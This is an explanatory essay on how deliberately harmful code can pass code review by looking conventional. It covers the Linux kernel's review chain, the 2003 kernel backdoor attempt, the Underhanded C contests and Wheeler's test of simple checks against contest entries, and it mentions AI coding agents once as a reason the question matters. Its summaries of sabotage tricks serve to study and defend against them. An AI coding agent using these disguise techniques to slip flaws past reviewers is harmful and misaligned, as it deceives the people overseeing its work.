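# Conventional-looking code and the scrutiny it gets from reviewers

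## What a code reviewer sees and decides

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before the project accepts it. Many companies, perhaps most, do this, and so do many open-source projects, which publish their source code and often take changes from strangers. Reviewers mainly look for mistakes and for code that other people will struggle to maintain. They are also one of the obstacles to sabotage, in which someone deliberately puts a flaw or harmful function into work that looks like a good-faith contribution.

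A reviewer with a long queue cannot study every line with equal care, and odd-looking lines are an obvious place to slow down. Anyone who wants to slip in harmful code therefore has a reason to make it look ordinary. It is less clear how much this helps the code avoid detection. The question now also matters in practice for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and submit code over many steps with little human direction.

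### From the author to the users

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, is a useful example because its developers have documented the whole process a change goes through. The author first writes a patch, a proposed change that lists the lines to remove and the lines to add, and emails it to a mailing list. On a hosting site such as GitHub, the author would instead open a pull request, which asks the project to accept the change.

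According to the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*, other developers on the mailing list first comment on a patch, and the author revises it. Then a maintainer, who has the authority to accept changes into a project, takes the patch into the part of the kernel that he or she looks after. The patch is now a commit, a change recorded in the project's history. Test versions combine many maintainers' work so that conflicts show up early. Finally, Linus Torvalds, who started the project, merges the commits into the main version, and users get them in a release.

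A typical release in the kernel's 5.x series could contain about 13,000 changes, and in the busiest two weeks of a cycle nearly 1,000 went in per day. Torvalds cannot read them all and doesn't try to. Of the more than 9,500 patches in one earlier release, he chose only 112 himself, a little over 1%. For the rest he relied on maintainers, who in turn relied on the maintainers below them, in what kernel developers call the "chain of trust". Most of these people also have day jobs, so a patch that isn't read closely near the bottom of the chain may well never be.

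Companies use more tools for code review. In *Critique*, Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs describe Google's most popular review tool. When an author uploads a change, the tool starts static analysis, which examines the source code automatically without running it. When the author asks for a review, the tool runs the tests and other checks the team has chosen, and a failure blocks the change. Reviewers comment, the author revises, and eventually somebody marks the change "looks good to me".

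Google asks for three approvals. Another engineer confirms that the code is correct and understandable and does what the author claims, an owner of that part of the codebase agrees that it belongs there, and someone trained in the programming language approves the style. In most reviews, one person gives all three. An author who owns the directory and has the language training needs only one colleague's approval.

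### What the reviewer has to go on

The changed lines are at the centre of the screen. Google's tool shows the old and new versions side by side, marks differences down to the character, and labels blocks that have only moved. Around the changed lines, the reviewer sees the author's identity, a description of the change, perhaps a link to a bug report, and the results of the tests and analysers. For some projects, a colour in the margin shows which lines a test has run.

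The Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* asks authors to use the patch description to convince the reviewer that there is a problem worth fixing, and to explain the change in plain English so that the reviewer can check the code against the explanation. This advice is sensible, but it also means that the reviewer comes to the code with the author's account of it already in mind.

The reviewer sees little of the surrounding program without looking for it, and can't tell from a passing test how the code behaves under conditions that nobody tested. On a public project, the reviewer often can't tell who is behind a name, or whether a second, supportive commenter is really a second person. Kernel authors add a sign-off line to each patch, but the line certifies their right to submit the code, not their motives. Many projects also publish a release package, the archive of files that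 others download and build. It can differ from the public repository, and someone who reviews patches never sees the difference.

The decision reviewers make on this basis is fairly modest. A kernel developer who gives a patch a "Reviewed-by" tag declares that it is worthwhile and free of known issues that would count against including it, but explicitly does not guarantee that it works. Google's engineers regard review as one of several defences and do not require it to be perfect. They rank finding errors below making sure that people can still understand the code years later. Reviewers normally start by assuming good faith. MIT Open Learning's *Code Review* guidance advises reviewers who want to suggest an alternative to assume that the author has already considered it. With honest colleagues, this assumption is polite and usually correct.

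### What style rules are for

Stylistic conformity is how closely a change matches the project's usual formatting, naming, comments, structure and description. Much of it has no effect on the running program. Kroah-Hartman, in *Proper Linux Kernel Coding Style*, concedes that formatting doesn't affect memory use, speed or anything else a normal user would see. Conformity helps people who read the code. Schwartz, in *Style Guides and Rules*, describes a codebase of more than two billion lines that receives about 60,000 changes a day from over 30,000 engineers. Schwartz argues that when all of it follows the same patterns, an expert can glance at unfamiliar code and focus on what matters.

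Some rules affect safety more directly. Google's guides restrict surprising language features, including a Python feature that lets a program select part of an object by a name stored as text. A reader can't easily see which parts such code will touch, and Schwartz warns that a security flaw there would be very hard to notice. The guides also require authors to show explicitly what they intend the code to do. Conformity is therefore more than camouflage, because following a good style guide makes some flaws harder to hide.

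Projects enforce these rules firmly. The Linux kernel documentation's *Getting the code right* warns that contributors who skip the basic style check can expect their patches to be rejected, "probably without even being read", and that many developers will ask for reformatting before they review anything. This complicates the idea that odd-looking code gets more scrutiny. In the kernel, a badly styled patch may get less reading than a tidy one, because it goes straight back to its author. Conformity is closer to a precondition for review, so the useful comparison is between patches that are all tidy enough to be read.

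Following local conventions is still decent evidence of care. An author who does so has probably read the neighbouring code and run the checker, and may have been careful elsewhere too. The evidence is weaker than it used to be because free tools now reformat code automatically, but names, comments and descriptions still take some thought.

Conventional-looking code reveals almost nothing about its author's intent. Conformity would be evidence of honesty only if honest authors conformed more often than saboteurs, and a saboteur who wants a patch accepted has every reason to conform. *Linux kernel coding style*, part of the kernel's documentation, jokingly advises against putting several statements on one line "unless you have something to hide", but a competent saboteur would follow that rule too.

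### One change in two styles

Suppose a project that follows the kernel's formatting rules needs a small function to keep a requested screen brightness from exceeding the maximum. One author sends this:

```c
static unsigned int limit_level(unsigned int level, unsigned int max)
{
	if (level > max)
		return max;

	return level;
}
```

Another sends this:

```c
static unsigned int LimitLevel( unsigned int RequestedLevel,
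  unsigned int MaximumLevel ) {
  unsigned int Result=RequestedLevel; if( Result>MaximumLevel ) Result=MaximumLevel;
  return Result; }
```

Both are correct, and they do exactly the same thing. A compiler would probably turn them into the same machine instructions.

A reviewer of the first version can go straight to what the code does and ask whether the project already has a function for this, where the maximum comes from, whether it could be wrong, and whether there is a test. A reviewer of the second version first asks why it has capital letters, cramped spacing and two statements on one line, and whether the author copied it from another project, and under what licence. The reviewer gets to the questions about the maximum and the test only after that, if they still have the patience.

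So the second version attracts more suspicion, though it is exactly as safe. It is harder to predict which version's *behaviour* will be checked more carefully. The foreign style might make a reviewer slow down and trace every step. It might equally use up the reviewer's attention on spacing, so that the author tidies the code and sends it back looking just like the first version, and nobody asks about the maximum. Google's engineers argue that when reviewers can expect consistent code, they can concentrate on whether it is correct and understandable. This is plausible, and the engineers have a lot of experience, but it is a claim about how reviewers' attention works and needs to be tested with measurements.

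### Code that is hard to read and code that is easy to misread

A reviewer can sometimes refuse a change just because the code looks odd. Obfuscated code is visibly hard to read, whether a person tangled it on purpose or a tool compressed it. Wheeler (2020) left it out of his study, *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, because a reviewer can immediately report that it is hard to understand and distrust it for that reason alone.

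Underhanded code looks correct but does something harmful. The organisers of the Underhanded C Contest, a programming competition, ask entrants to make it as readable and innocent-looking as possible. Wheeler (2021), in a post to a security mailing list, wrote that such code is easy to understand *wrongly*. A reviewer reading obfuscated code knows that they haven't understood it, whereas a reviewer reading underhanded code thinks they have and sees no obvious reason to keep checking.

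Malicious code often looks like an ordinary mistake, too. Many of the samples that Wheeler collected rely on errors that programmers in the language make by accident, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. The kernel's style guide warns of another common mistake, in which a program tries to clean up something it never created after running into an error. A patch with that mistake would look the same whether its author was tired or malicious, so a reviewer need not find any sign of intent in the code. The security company Veracode (2007) described the same limit for automatic scanning, stating that no program can determine the intent behind an application's logic.

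This gives the saboteur plausible deniability, meaning that a harmful change could pass for an honest mistake if someone found it. A saboteur whose patch fails review can apologise, fix it and try again later. To classify a flaw as deliberate, investigators usually need evidence besides the flaw itself, such as a false identity, a pattern of behaviour or a confession. Any count of known sabotage is therefore incomplete and hard to correct. Some bugs that maintainers fixed years ago as accidents may have been deliberate.

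A reviewer does not need to decide whether a dangerous bug was deliberate, because it is grounds for rejection either way. A test or analyser that catches an accidental bug will generally catch the same bug when someone has planted it. The difficulty is getting a person or a tool to examine the line that contains the bug.

### Three explanations for a missed flaw

A harmful change that follows all of a project's conventions could get through review for at least three different reasons, which call for different remedies. Its approval alone therefore doesn't show that the style fooled the reviewers.

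Familiar style may make reviewers read less closely. Schwartz's expert glances at consistent code and focuses on the important part. This saves time, which is the purpose of the rules, but it also means the expert reads quickly past whatever seemed unimportant. If this is the mechanism, reviewers should spend less time on conforming code and miss more flaws of every kind in it, including accidental bugs. A project could respond by slowing reviewers down on sensitive files or asking them specific questions about behaviour.

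Familiar style may instead only remove the cues that would have drawn attention. Reviewers would then read tidy code as carefully as any other, but the harmful change would lack oddness, which is one of the things that makes them stop. If so, deliberate flaws should get through about as often as accidental flaws of the same type in equally tidy code, and awkward formatting should help reviewers only when it falls on or near the harmful line. Tests and analysers that ignore appearance would do more than telling people to concentrate harder, which would achieve little.

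Reviewers may go easy on conventional-looking code because they trust its author rather than because of its style. The people who write most fluently in a project's style are mostly those who have been there for years, so a reviewer who is lenient with a tidy patch may be responding to a familiar name. The Linux kernel documentation's *HOWTO do Linux kernel development* says reviewers will judge a patch "on its technical merits and those alone". That is hard to reconcile with a chain of trust, or with the kernel's own advice that tags from reviewers known for thoroughness normally improve a patch's chances. Google is more open about relying on trust, and Sadowski and colleagues list trust in colleagues among the principles behind their tool, giving the example of letting authors deal with minor comments without a further check. If trust explains the missed flaw, reviewers should still examine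 a stranger's immaculate patch closely but let a veteran's untidy one through. Hiding the author's name should then remove most of the apparent effect of style.

Patch size complicates all three. According to the same kernel guide for newcomers, a maintainer may apply a five-line patch with "barely a second glance", while a 500-line patch can take hours to review. A short, tidy change from a regular contributor might escape attention for any of these reasons, or several at once. An experimenter can vary style, name and length separately, but a real attacker has no reason to, because someone who has spent months working with a project will have picked up its style, earned some trust and learned to keep patches small.

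## 2003 to 2020: an attempt on the Linux kernel, the contests and a test of defences

On 4 November 2003, somebody added two lines to a copy of the Linux kernel's source code. They looked like a routine check for invalid input but were a backdoor, a hidden way into a system put there on purpose. Any program that made a particular unusual request could have used it to take over the machine. The attempt lasted about a day. Wheeler reasonably cites it as a sign that underhanded code is more than an academic worry. It is a strange example of code review at work, though, because no reviewer had approved the lines and the man who caught them didn't understand them at first.

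### Two lines that nobody had approved

In 2003, Linux kernel developers kept the master copy of the code in a system called BitKeeper. Every change came with a short explanation and a pointer to the record of its approval, as the computer scientist Ed Felten describes in Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013). Some developers disliked BitKeeper, so BitMover, the company behind it, also published a copy through an older system, CVS. Software generated that copy from the master, so people had no reason to edit it by hand. Someone apparently broke into the CVS server and edited the copy directly, under the user name of David Miller, a known kernel developer, who denied any part in it. One of the new entries in the file's history included an apology for having worked on the wrong file.

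The lines sat in a function that lets one program wait for another to finish. On a quick reading, they seemed to reject a request that combined certain options and came from root, the administrator account with full control of the system. But in the C language, one equals sign sets a value and two compare values. The code used one, so it made the user root instead of checking whether the user was root.

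Programmers make this slip all the time. The security consultant Ryan Russell told Poulsen (2003), in *Thwarted Linux backdoor hints at smarter hacks*, that the result was "indistinguishable from an accidental bug". Compilers, which translate source code into runnable programs, often warn about it, but a developer on the kernel mailing list noticed that the way this line was written would have prevented the usual warning.

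Larry McVoy, BitMover's founder, found the change without reading it. McVoy (2003), in *BK2CVS problem*, told the mailing list that a scheduled job compared the files on the public server with the company's own and sent an email if they differed. The three newest entries in the file's history lacked the usual pointer. Other accounts emphasise the missing pointers. Jonathan Corbet of the Linux news site LWN, quoted in InfoQ's *A Look Back at the Linux Kernel Backdoor* (2013), wrote that the changes without pointers "stood out immediately", and Felten also begins with the missing pointer. Both versions attribute the discovery to a mismatch in the records, but McVoy's order of events is probably right because he received the email.

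Felten had at first given a different account. In *Linux Backdoor Attempt Thwarted*, posted soon after the attempt on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he wrote that open-source developers "did read the code and spot the problem". A commenter replied that BitMover's tool had flagged a problem first, and that people recognised the backdoor only in the discussion that followed. The correction matters here because it credits the initial detection to record-keeping rather than to people reading the code.

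McVoy's first message described an annoyance for CVS users and didn't include the code, so another developer asked to see it out of curiosity. Ten minutes after McVoy posted the lines, someone replied that they looked odd. A quarter of an hour later, Chad Kitching asked whether this was an attempt to backdoor the kernel. McVoy answered, "Good eyes, I missed that."

An expert who knew that someone had tampered with the file copied out the harmful lines without seeing what they did, but several colleagues worked it out within half an hour. Those colleagues were reading only those two lines, and they knew that an intruder had probably written them. A reviewer of an ordinary patch has neither advantage. Andreas Dilger, another developer in the discussion, thought that if the change had got into the kernel without review, it might have taken "a good while to find".

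The formatting was ordinary and gave the readers no clue. Kitching noticed instead that the next line of the function overwrote the error code, so the supposed check would have achieved nothing even if it had been written in good faith. InfoQ points out that a function for waiting has no reason to deal with the user's identity. Both clues concern the code's purpose, so a reviewer could notice either one in perfectly styled code, but only by asking why the lines were there.

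It is less clear how close the backdoor came to ordinary users. Torvalds replied on the mailing list that it had no route into a release. Changes reached him by email or through BitKeeper. He said he would read any emailed change to core files and expect an explanation, and that BitKeeper users wouldn't have started from the CVS copy. Theodore Ts'o, another senior developer, thought a company that built its own Linux from the CVS copy might have picked up the backdoor. McVoy worried that a developer who used CVS could have unknowingly included the two lines in a patch. Only McVoy's scenario would have put the backdoor in front of a reviewer, and nobody can know whether the reviewer would have noticed it.

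Ts'o was more concerned about a different attack, in which someone posing as a trusted developer emailed Torvalds a small patch that claimed to fix a bug, mixed in with other plausible changes. He wanted developers to sign their changes cryptographically, so that anyone could check who had written them. Signatures would have made this impersonation harder, but they would not have stopped a developer from submitting a harmful patch under their own name.

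InfoQ suggests changing the program's design so that only one small module can alter a user's permissions. The 2003 line would then have failed to compile outside that module, and reviewers could have focused their suspicion on the module itself. This defence has the advantage that it doesn't depend on anyone finding the code odd.

### Contests in looking innocent

In *Thwarted Linux backdoor* (2003), Douglas Jones, a computer scientist at the University of Iowa, wrote that anyone who examined the code of voting machines had to be ready for hacks as subtle as the one attempted on Linux. Within a year, programmers were writing such hacks for fun.

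Horn (2004), in *Obfuscated Vote Counting Contest*, invited programmers to submit code that appeared to count votes correctly but didn't. Horn announced the contest a few weeks before that year's US presidential election and said that "obviously incorrect code" was not welcome. Under the rules in Horn (2004), *The Obfuscated V contest*, a program could favour a candidate every time, or count correctly until election day and miscount only then. Judges would inspect the entries by eye, choose the one that "appears most correct", and then run it. That entry would win if it miscounted. Entrants got bonus points if the total number of votes still came out right.

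The contest inspired Scott Craver, whose name appears among Horn's entrants, to start the Underhanded C Contest at Binghamton University in 2005. It ran every year until 2009 and again from 2013 to 2015. In *2009 Winners!*, Craver (2013) apologised for taking more than three years to announce the 2009 results and doubled the prize to a $200 gift certificate.

The task in the Underhanded C Contest's *The 2009 challenge* (2009) was to write a program that routed airline luggage but sent a bag astray if a disgruntled check-in clerk typed the right comment into its record. The scoring rules are a fairly good account of what experienced programmers thought would fool a reader. Short, readable programs scored more because a flaw is harder to hide in them. Programs also scored more if the flaw, once found, could pass for a beginner's mistake, or if nothing looked wrong under syntax colouring, the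 feature of code editors that shows comments, text and instructions in different colours. This colouring can expose an instruction disguised as a comment, which might fool someone reading in black and white.

The judges liked programs that misled the eye without using obscure language features. The 99-line winner depended on one missing punctuation mark in a list. A 71-line runner-up included unnecessary terms in a comparison. The judges thought these set up a pattern that fooled the reader, and looked just amateurish enough to make the flaw seem innocent. Another entrant repeated the same few lines for every field in the record, which made the line that mattered "repetitive and predictable". This comes close to the idea that familiar-looking code makes people read less carefully. The entrants created this familiarity within a page or two, without relying on a project's style guide.

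*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) describes a more serious task, which the organisers designed with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce the danger from nuclear and other weapons. The program had to compare radiation readings from a warhead with a reference, and let a fake pass. More than 40 people entered, and about a third of them used the same trick, which relied on arithmetic with an undefined result. The judges were mostly unimpressed by it, because careful programmers get nervous when they see a division without a check for zero, so the omission was likely to draw attention in review. They also marked one entry as suspicious for its elaborate error handling, and another because it copied a simple list into a complicated structure for no good reason.

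So the judges' suspicions mostly concerned what the code did. They noticed missing precautions and unnecessary code, much as the kernel developers had noticed a check that tested nothing. Layout could still help an author hide a bug, because a reader who has seen a pattern a few times has a good reason to stop looking at it. In the program with the complicated structure, several functions ended the same way and one ended almost the same way. Craver calls the resulting bug "perceptual".

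The most direct comment on reviewers' attention came from a smaller competition, the 2015 JavaScript Misdirection Contest, which drew 40 entries, 34 of them valid. Wheeler quotes the organiser, Peter Jaric, who wrote when announcing the winner that he found it "easier to skip over code that has a good comment above it". He also admired entrants who put a link to a popular programming forum next to strange code. Reviewers often see such links in honest work, where programmers use them to explain why the code has to be strange.

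This admission against interest deserves some weight because Jaric was looking for tricks at the time, but it is one person's impression. Jaric did not time anything or compare commented code with uncommented code, and it is unclear from the remark whether the comments saved the reader effort or earned the reader's trust.

Contests also covered cryptography from 2014 to 2018 and, in 2017, Solidity, a language for programs that manage money on a blockchain. A contest for the Rust language attracted no entrants. The cryptography winners mostly relied on highly technical weaknesses in the cryptographic methods themselves. Wheeler concludes that only specialists can review such code properly. This seems right, since a general reviewer could read every line carefully and still miss the weakness.

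The contests show that skilled people can write short, readable programs that do something harmful, and that other skilled people admire the results. They don't show how often such programs would get past a reviewer, which leaves a large gap in this evidence about code review. Organisers mostly publish the winners, which were chosen because they were the best disguised. Wheeler asked for the full set of Underhanded C entries but had not received it by the time he published.

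The judges knew that every program contained a trick, so they could keep looking until they found it and never had to worry about accusing an honest colleague. No organiser mixed harmless programs in with the entries, or had judges read the same flaw in tidy and untidy code. Only controlled studies of reviewers provide that kind of comparison, and without it nobody can tell how much of an entry's success came from its appearance.

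The contests hardly tested stylistic conformity either, because each entry was a small standalone program with no surrounding project whose naming and structure it could imitate. The judges rewarded code that would look innocent to a stranger, but a maintainer who has worked on the same files for ten years may notice different things.

### Forty entries and five simple checks

Horn published the code of every entry that the judges had scored, including the bad ones, so somebody could test defences against them. Wheeler, of the Institute for Defense Analyses (a non-profit that does research for the US government), did this in 2020. He had found no evidence that anyone had measured such defences against underhanded code before.

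He left out one entry because the published version contained no attack, and searched the other 40 for the harmful lines. Twenty-five of them fell into five recurring kinds. Nine misused C macros, which replace one piece of text with another before compilation. Seven relied on letters that look like digits, and five read or wrote outside the memory allocated to them. Two hid instructions in what looked like a comment, and two set a value where they should have compared it, the mistake the 2003 attacker had pretended to make.

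Tools that look for many of these errors already exist. Wheeler chose five simple checks and worked out which entries each would catch. His tables give these totals:

| Check | How Wheeler got the result | Entries caught |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler warnings | Ran the compiler | 15 |
| Strict limits on text replacement | Judged from the code | 9 |
| Ban on names that look like digits | Judged from the code | 8 |
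| Run-time memory check | Predicted from how the tool works | 5 |
| Syntax colouring, with reformatting of comments | Judged from the code | 2 |

Some entries triggered more than one check, and 30 of the 40 triggered at least one. A compiler warning about misleading indentation should have caught another, but it failed to appear, and Wheeler reported the fault to the compiler's developers. He judged that six of the remaining nine would look suspicious to a human reviewer. That left three, or 7.5% of the 40, that neither triggered a check nor looked suspicious.

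Compiler warnings were the most useful defence. A compiler analyses a program's structure in order to translate it, and it can flag code that is legal but usually wrong, however professional the code looks. Horn had one category for programs that always cheated and another for programs that waited until election day to cheat. In both, the highest-scoring entry produced a warning that pointed to the attack.

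A run-time memory check tracks which areas of memory a program may use at any moment and reports any access outside them, but it makes the program run about half as fast. It can only report errors that happen during the run. Three of the five entries that Wheeler expected it to catch were in the election-day category, and a tester who ran one of them on a day in June might well have seen nothing. Testers would have to try the right date, or the operators would have to leave the check on during the election and accept the loss of speed.

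Under forced reformatting, a tool lays out everyone's code in one standard way that the author can't influence. Indentation and line breaks then follow the real structure of the program, so an instruction can't look like part of a comment or appear to belong to a different part of the program. Programmers who use Google's language Go have largely accepted this already, and in one survey 70% of Go code matched the standard tool's output.

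Wheeler scored reformatting only where it exposed hidden instructions in comments, so its total of two is probably low. Full reformatting would very likely have exposed the misleading indentation that the compiler missed. He also warns that people write reformatting tools for non-malicious code and that a saboteur might exploit bugs in them. He suggests compiling the program before and after reformatting to confirm that its meaning hasn't changed.

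Wheeler is less confident about syntax colouring. He opened one underhanded Python sample in a colour editor and didn't notice the difference in colour, even though he knew the sample contained a trick. He recommends using colour anyway but doubts that it is enough.

### How far to trust the result

Three quarters is an impressive catch rate for five simple checks, but such rates tend to fall on new data. Wheeler chose the checks after studying the entries, so they were always likely to do well on them. He acknowledges this and replies that he only wanted to show that simple checks can often work, which the study does show. It gives no reliable estimate of what the same checks would catch in a new set of attacks. For that, he would have had to fix the checks in advance and test them on another contest.

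He also ran only the compiler warnings. For the other 15 of the 30 entries, he reasoned that a check would work if someone applied it. Most of this reasoning looks safe, since a ban on a confusing name would clearly stop an attack that depends on the name. But tools don't always work as documented, and he wouldn't have known about the warning that failed to appear if he hadn't run it.

The figure of three survivors depends on Wheeler's judgement of what looks suspicious. Without that judgement, ten entries got past the checks as they actually worked. He marked 15 of the 40 entries as suspicious, including three of the eight that Horn's judges had scored highest. The judges also gave credit for creativity, so the two verdicts aren't strictly comparable, but experienced people evidently disagree about what looks odd. Wheeler was also not a typical reader. He had entered two of the 40 programs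 himself, and he knew where the harmful lines were when he decided whether a reviewer would have been wary of them.

The entrants had no reason to guard against Wheeler's tools, because they wrote for human judges in 2004 and he used a compiler version from many years later. A real saboteur can run the current compiler and revise the code until the warnings stop. Compiler warnings caught both contest entries that set a value instead of comparing it, but the 2003 kernel attacker had used the same trick in a form that produced no warning.

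Wheeler also did not run the checks on harmless code, so the study gives no false-positive rate (the share of harmless changes that a check wrongly flags). Many of the entries also contained ordinary mistakes that set off warnings. Wheeler rightly left these out of his count, but a reviewer would have seen all the warnings together. If a project's code already produces hundreds of warnings, one more that points to a backdoor won't get much attention.

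The study's other results are more favourable to the checks than its headline result. Thirty-one of the 40 programs miscounted votes regardless of the date, and Wheeler notes that good tests would expose all of these. They included the three programs that got past the checks. One failed to set up part of a table properly, one treated data as the wrong type, and one tested the same condition twice instead of testing two different ones. Someone could have found the problem without reading the code, by running a few sample ballots through the programs and counting the results by hand.

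In his tables, the checks caught 21 of the 25 entries he considered unsuspicious and nine of the 15 he considered suspicious. With so few entries the difference could be chance, and he made most of the judgements on both sides himself. But there is a plausible explanation. An author who wants to look innocent does well to imitate a common mistake, and the tools look for common mistakes. The odder programs often did something so unusual that nobody had written a check for it, and the same oddness might have made a human reader stop at them. If this holds more widely, tools and readers each catch much of what the other misses, and looking ordinary is much less useful against a project that relies on both.

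The study also contains some discouraging evidence about how well people read code. Horn, who organised the contest, knew that every program was malicious and had a good idea why, yet Wheeler found that four of his published one-line explanations were wrong, misleading or attached to code without the attack. One pointed to a harmless oddity when the real fault was elsewhere in the program. Another described an attack that depended on a special instruction to the compiler, which Horn had lost. A third accompanied the entry that Wheeler excluded, whose published code counted votes correctly. The fourth was merely confusing.

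Wheeler found the attacks easier to spot as he went along, and suggests that training reviewers on samples might greatly improve their chances. But he acknowledges that his list ran roughly from the hardest to the easiest, so the attacks would have become easier to spot even without practice. His suggestion would be easy to test with a shuffled list.

### What the Solidity developers changed

The developers of Solidity used their contest to improve the language. Many of the 2017 entrants had given something of their own the same name as a Solidity built-in, so that a reader who recognised the name would misunderstand the line. The developers had added warnings about this shortly before the contest began, but one of them, Christian Reitwiessner, wrote afterwards, in a post that Wheeler quotes, that the solution was incomplete and work on it was continuing. The developers also concluded that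 their tools could detect some of the other attacks with a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once.

Another common approach was harder for the developers to prevent. A Solidity program can receive money without running the code that records it, and several entrants exploited the resulting difference between the program's recorded and actual balances. Reitwiessner called this "quite tricky" to solve within the language. Wheeler notes that the developers could at least make attacks of this sort harder and write down what reviewers should look for.

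## Experiments on code style and reviewers' attention

The contest judges knew that every program they read contained a trick, but ordinary reviewers have no such warning. Researchers have studied ordinary reviewers in two main ways. Some have searched the records of past pull requests for signs that changes in an unfamiliar style fare worse. These records cover tens of thousands of real changes but rarely show how closely anyone read them. Others have planted security flaws in a change, given it to volunteers and counted how many noticed the flaws. These experiments show what reviewers find, but the ones described below did not vary the style of the code.

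### Measuring how ordinary code looks

To compare thousands of changes, researchers need a numerical score for how well each one fits its project. One way to get this score is to train a language model on the project's existing code. These models are far simpler than a modern chatbot. The model used in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues, 2016) estimates how likely each token (a single name, symbol or keyword) is from the few tokens next to it. It also keeps a separate count of patterns in the file it is examining, because programmers often repeat themselves within a file.

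The usual measure of surprise is cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ p over all the tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually appeared. For a piece of code with N tokens:

H = −(1/N) × [log₂ p(t₁) + log₂ p(t₂) + … + log₂ p(t_N)]

Cross-entropy is measured in bits per token. A token with a probability of one half contributes one bit, and each halving of the probability adds another. Low cross-entropy means the code closely resembles the code the model was trained on.

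For example, the main step in the brightness function from the first section is to test whether the requested level exceeds the maximum. The table gives invented probabilities that a model trained on kernel-style code might assign to this test in each of the two styles.

| Familiar version | p | Bits | Foreign version | p | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `if` | 1/8 | 3 | `if` | 1/8 | 3 |
| `(` | 1 | 0 | `(` | 1 | 0 |
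| `level` | 1/16 | 4 | `Result` | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| `>` | 1/4 | 2 | `>` | 1/4 | 2 |
| `max` | 1/8 | 3 | `MaximumLevel` | 1/8,192 | 13 |
| `)` | 1 | 0 | `)` | 1 | 0 |

The familiar version averages 2 bits per token (12 bits over six tokens), and the foreign version averages about 4.7 (28 bits over six). The unfamiliar names account for the whole difference. The foreign version's cramped spacing doesn't count, because spaces aren't tokens.

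Cross-entropy also reflects things that have little to do with style. The first feature of its kind in a project will use names and functions that are new to the model, however neatly the author writes. Ray and colleagues cite a harmless line that set up a new way of logging events in Facebook's toolkit for Android apps. It scored 9.9 bits because the project contained nothing like it. A high score can mean that the code looks foreign or that it does something new, and a study that relies on the score alone can't fully separate the two.

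### Familiar style and acceptance

Hellendoorn, Devanbu and Bacchelli (2015), in *Will they like this?*, used language models to compare contributions with the code of the projects that received them. Rejected changes were significantly less similar to the project's code than accepted ones. The less similar changes were also more likely to get a thorough review. Of the results from past records, this one bears most directly on scrutiny, and it is what a saboteur would hope for, since it implies that familiar-looking changes were less likely to be reviewed thoroughly.

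It is harder to say that appearance was the cause. An unfamiliar change may be complicated, risky or new, and a sensible reviewer would look hard at it however it was formatted. Hellendoorn and colleagues also found that more experienced contributors conformed more closely to the project's style, so trust in a familiar contributor could explain the result too.

Zou, Xuan and colleagues (2019), in *How does code style inconsistency affect pull request integration?*, used 37 specific rules instead of a language model, covering such things as line length, tabs, capitalisation of names and the presence of explanatory comments. They collected 50,092 closed pull requests from 117 Java projects on GitHub and ran a style checker on the modified files before and after each change. A pull request scored a point for each rule on which at least one file's status changed. The median score was 1, the mean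 was 2.1 and the highest was 28.

The projects merged about 82% of these requests and were somewhat less likely to merge the inconsistent ones. Zou and colleagues measured the effect of style by comparing how much of the variation in outcomes a statistical model explained with and without the style score. The effect was 3.11%, on a scale where 2% is the minimum for a small effect and 15% for a medium one. Only two rules, on tabs and line length, had even a small effect individually.

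The author's record mattered much more than style. Zou and colleagues put their variables on a common scale. A one-step increase in style inconsistency reduced the odds of merging by about a quarter, while a one-step increase in the number of the author's previously merged requests multiplied the odds by about 2.4. Earlier success may reflect skill as well as reputation, so this isn't a pure measure of trust. But it suggests that a saboteur would gain more from a history of accepted work than from consistent style.

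Even the small effect of style is probably overstated. A large pull request touches more files and has more chances to break a rule, and the style score had a correlation of 0.74 with the number of files changed. Zou and colleagues removed from the size measures whatever the style score could predict, but left the style score as it was. This attributed the overlap between size and style to style, so some of the apparent effect of style may be an effect of size.

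The 3.11% also doesn't match the paper's definition of effect size, which counts only the variation that style and the other measured factors explain. The calculation uses figures that include differences between projects as well. Applying the stated definition to the published numbers gives about 1.6%, which is below the threshold for a small effect.

The scoring also has odd consequences. An author could score points for inconsistency by tidying a messy file, but would score nothing for adding another overlong line to a file that already had one. These faults make it hard to treat the study's score as a measure of what a reviewer would notice, though they don't make the study useless.

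Inconsistent pull requests also took longer to close, with an effect that Zou and colleagues put at 4.82%. The researchers measured the time from submission to closure, which had a median of about 16 hours and a mean of more than eight days. Most of that time is presumably waiting, and some of the extra delay may come from contributors fixing their formatting, so a longer time to closure does not necessarily mean extra scrutiny.

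Other studies of acceptance reached different conclusions about how much code quality matters. Lenarduzzi, Nikkola and colleagues (2020), in *Does code quality affect pull request acceptance?*, looked at about 36,000 pull requests in 28 Java projects. A static analysis tool reported 4.7 million flaws in them, including style violations and security problems, and these had no influence on acceptance. Azeem, Shafiq and colleagues, in *Code smells in pull requests*, looked for "code smells", signs of poor design such as overlong functions, in 21,000 requests from 25 Java projects. They found them in 37% of accepted requests and 44% of rejected ones. Neither result shows whether conforming to a project's conventions affects acceptance, because a newcomer who writes clean code in a consistently messy project will stand out.

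Conforming code could have a higher acceptance rate even if reviewers read it more carefully, because some projects, like the kernel, may send untidy patches back unread. Review records can't easily show how carefully reviewers read the code, since a reviewer who reads closely and has no complaints may leave the same short approval as one who barely looked.

Some evidence supports Google's view that uniform code saves people effort, though it comes from comparing whole projects. NUS Computing's *Can I Touch Your Code?* describes an analysis of more than five million files from 1,817 JavaScript projects. Projects with more inconsistent styles made less technical progress, measured by such things as lines changed and issues closed. Well-run projects may simply be better at both keeping a consistent style and making progress.

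### Why odd code deserves some suspicion

Reviewers have statistical grounds for slowing down at odd-looking code. Ray and colleagues examined 7,139 bug fixes in ten Java projects, using one busy year from each. They treated the lines that a fix deleted or changed as buggy, and traced them back through monthly copies of the code. Buggy lines were less predictable, averaging 6.21 bits of entropy per token compared with 5.34 for other lines.

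That gap is real but small compared with the spread of scores among both buggy and good lines. Ray and colleagues report a standardised difference of 0.26. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen buggy line would look stranger than a randomly chosen good one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The difference was larger, at 0.61, for fixes that removed a single line, where programmers were less likely to have mixed in unrelated changes. On the same assumption, that raises the 57% to about 67%.

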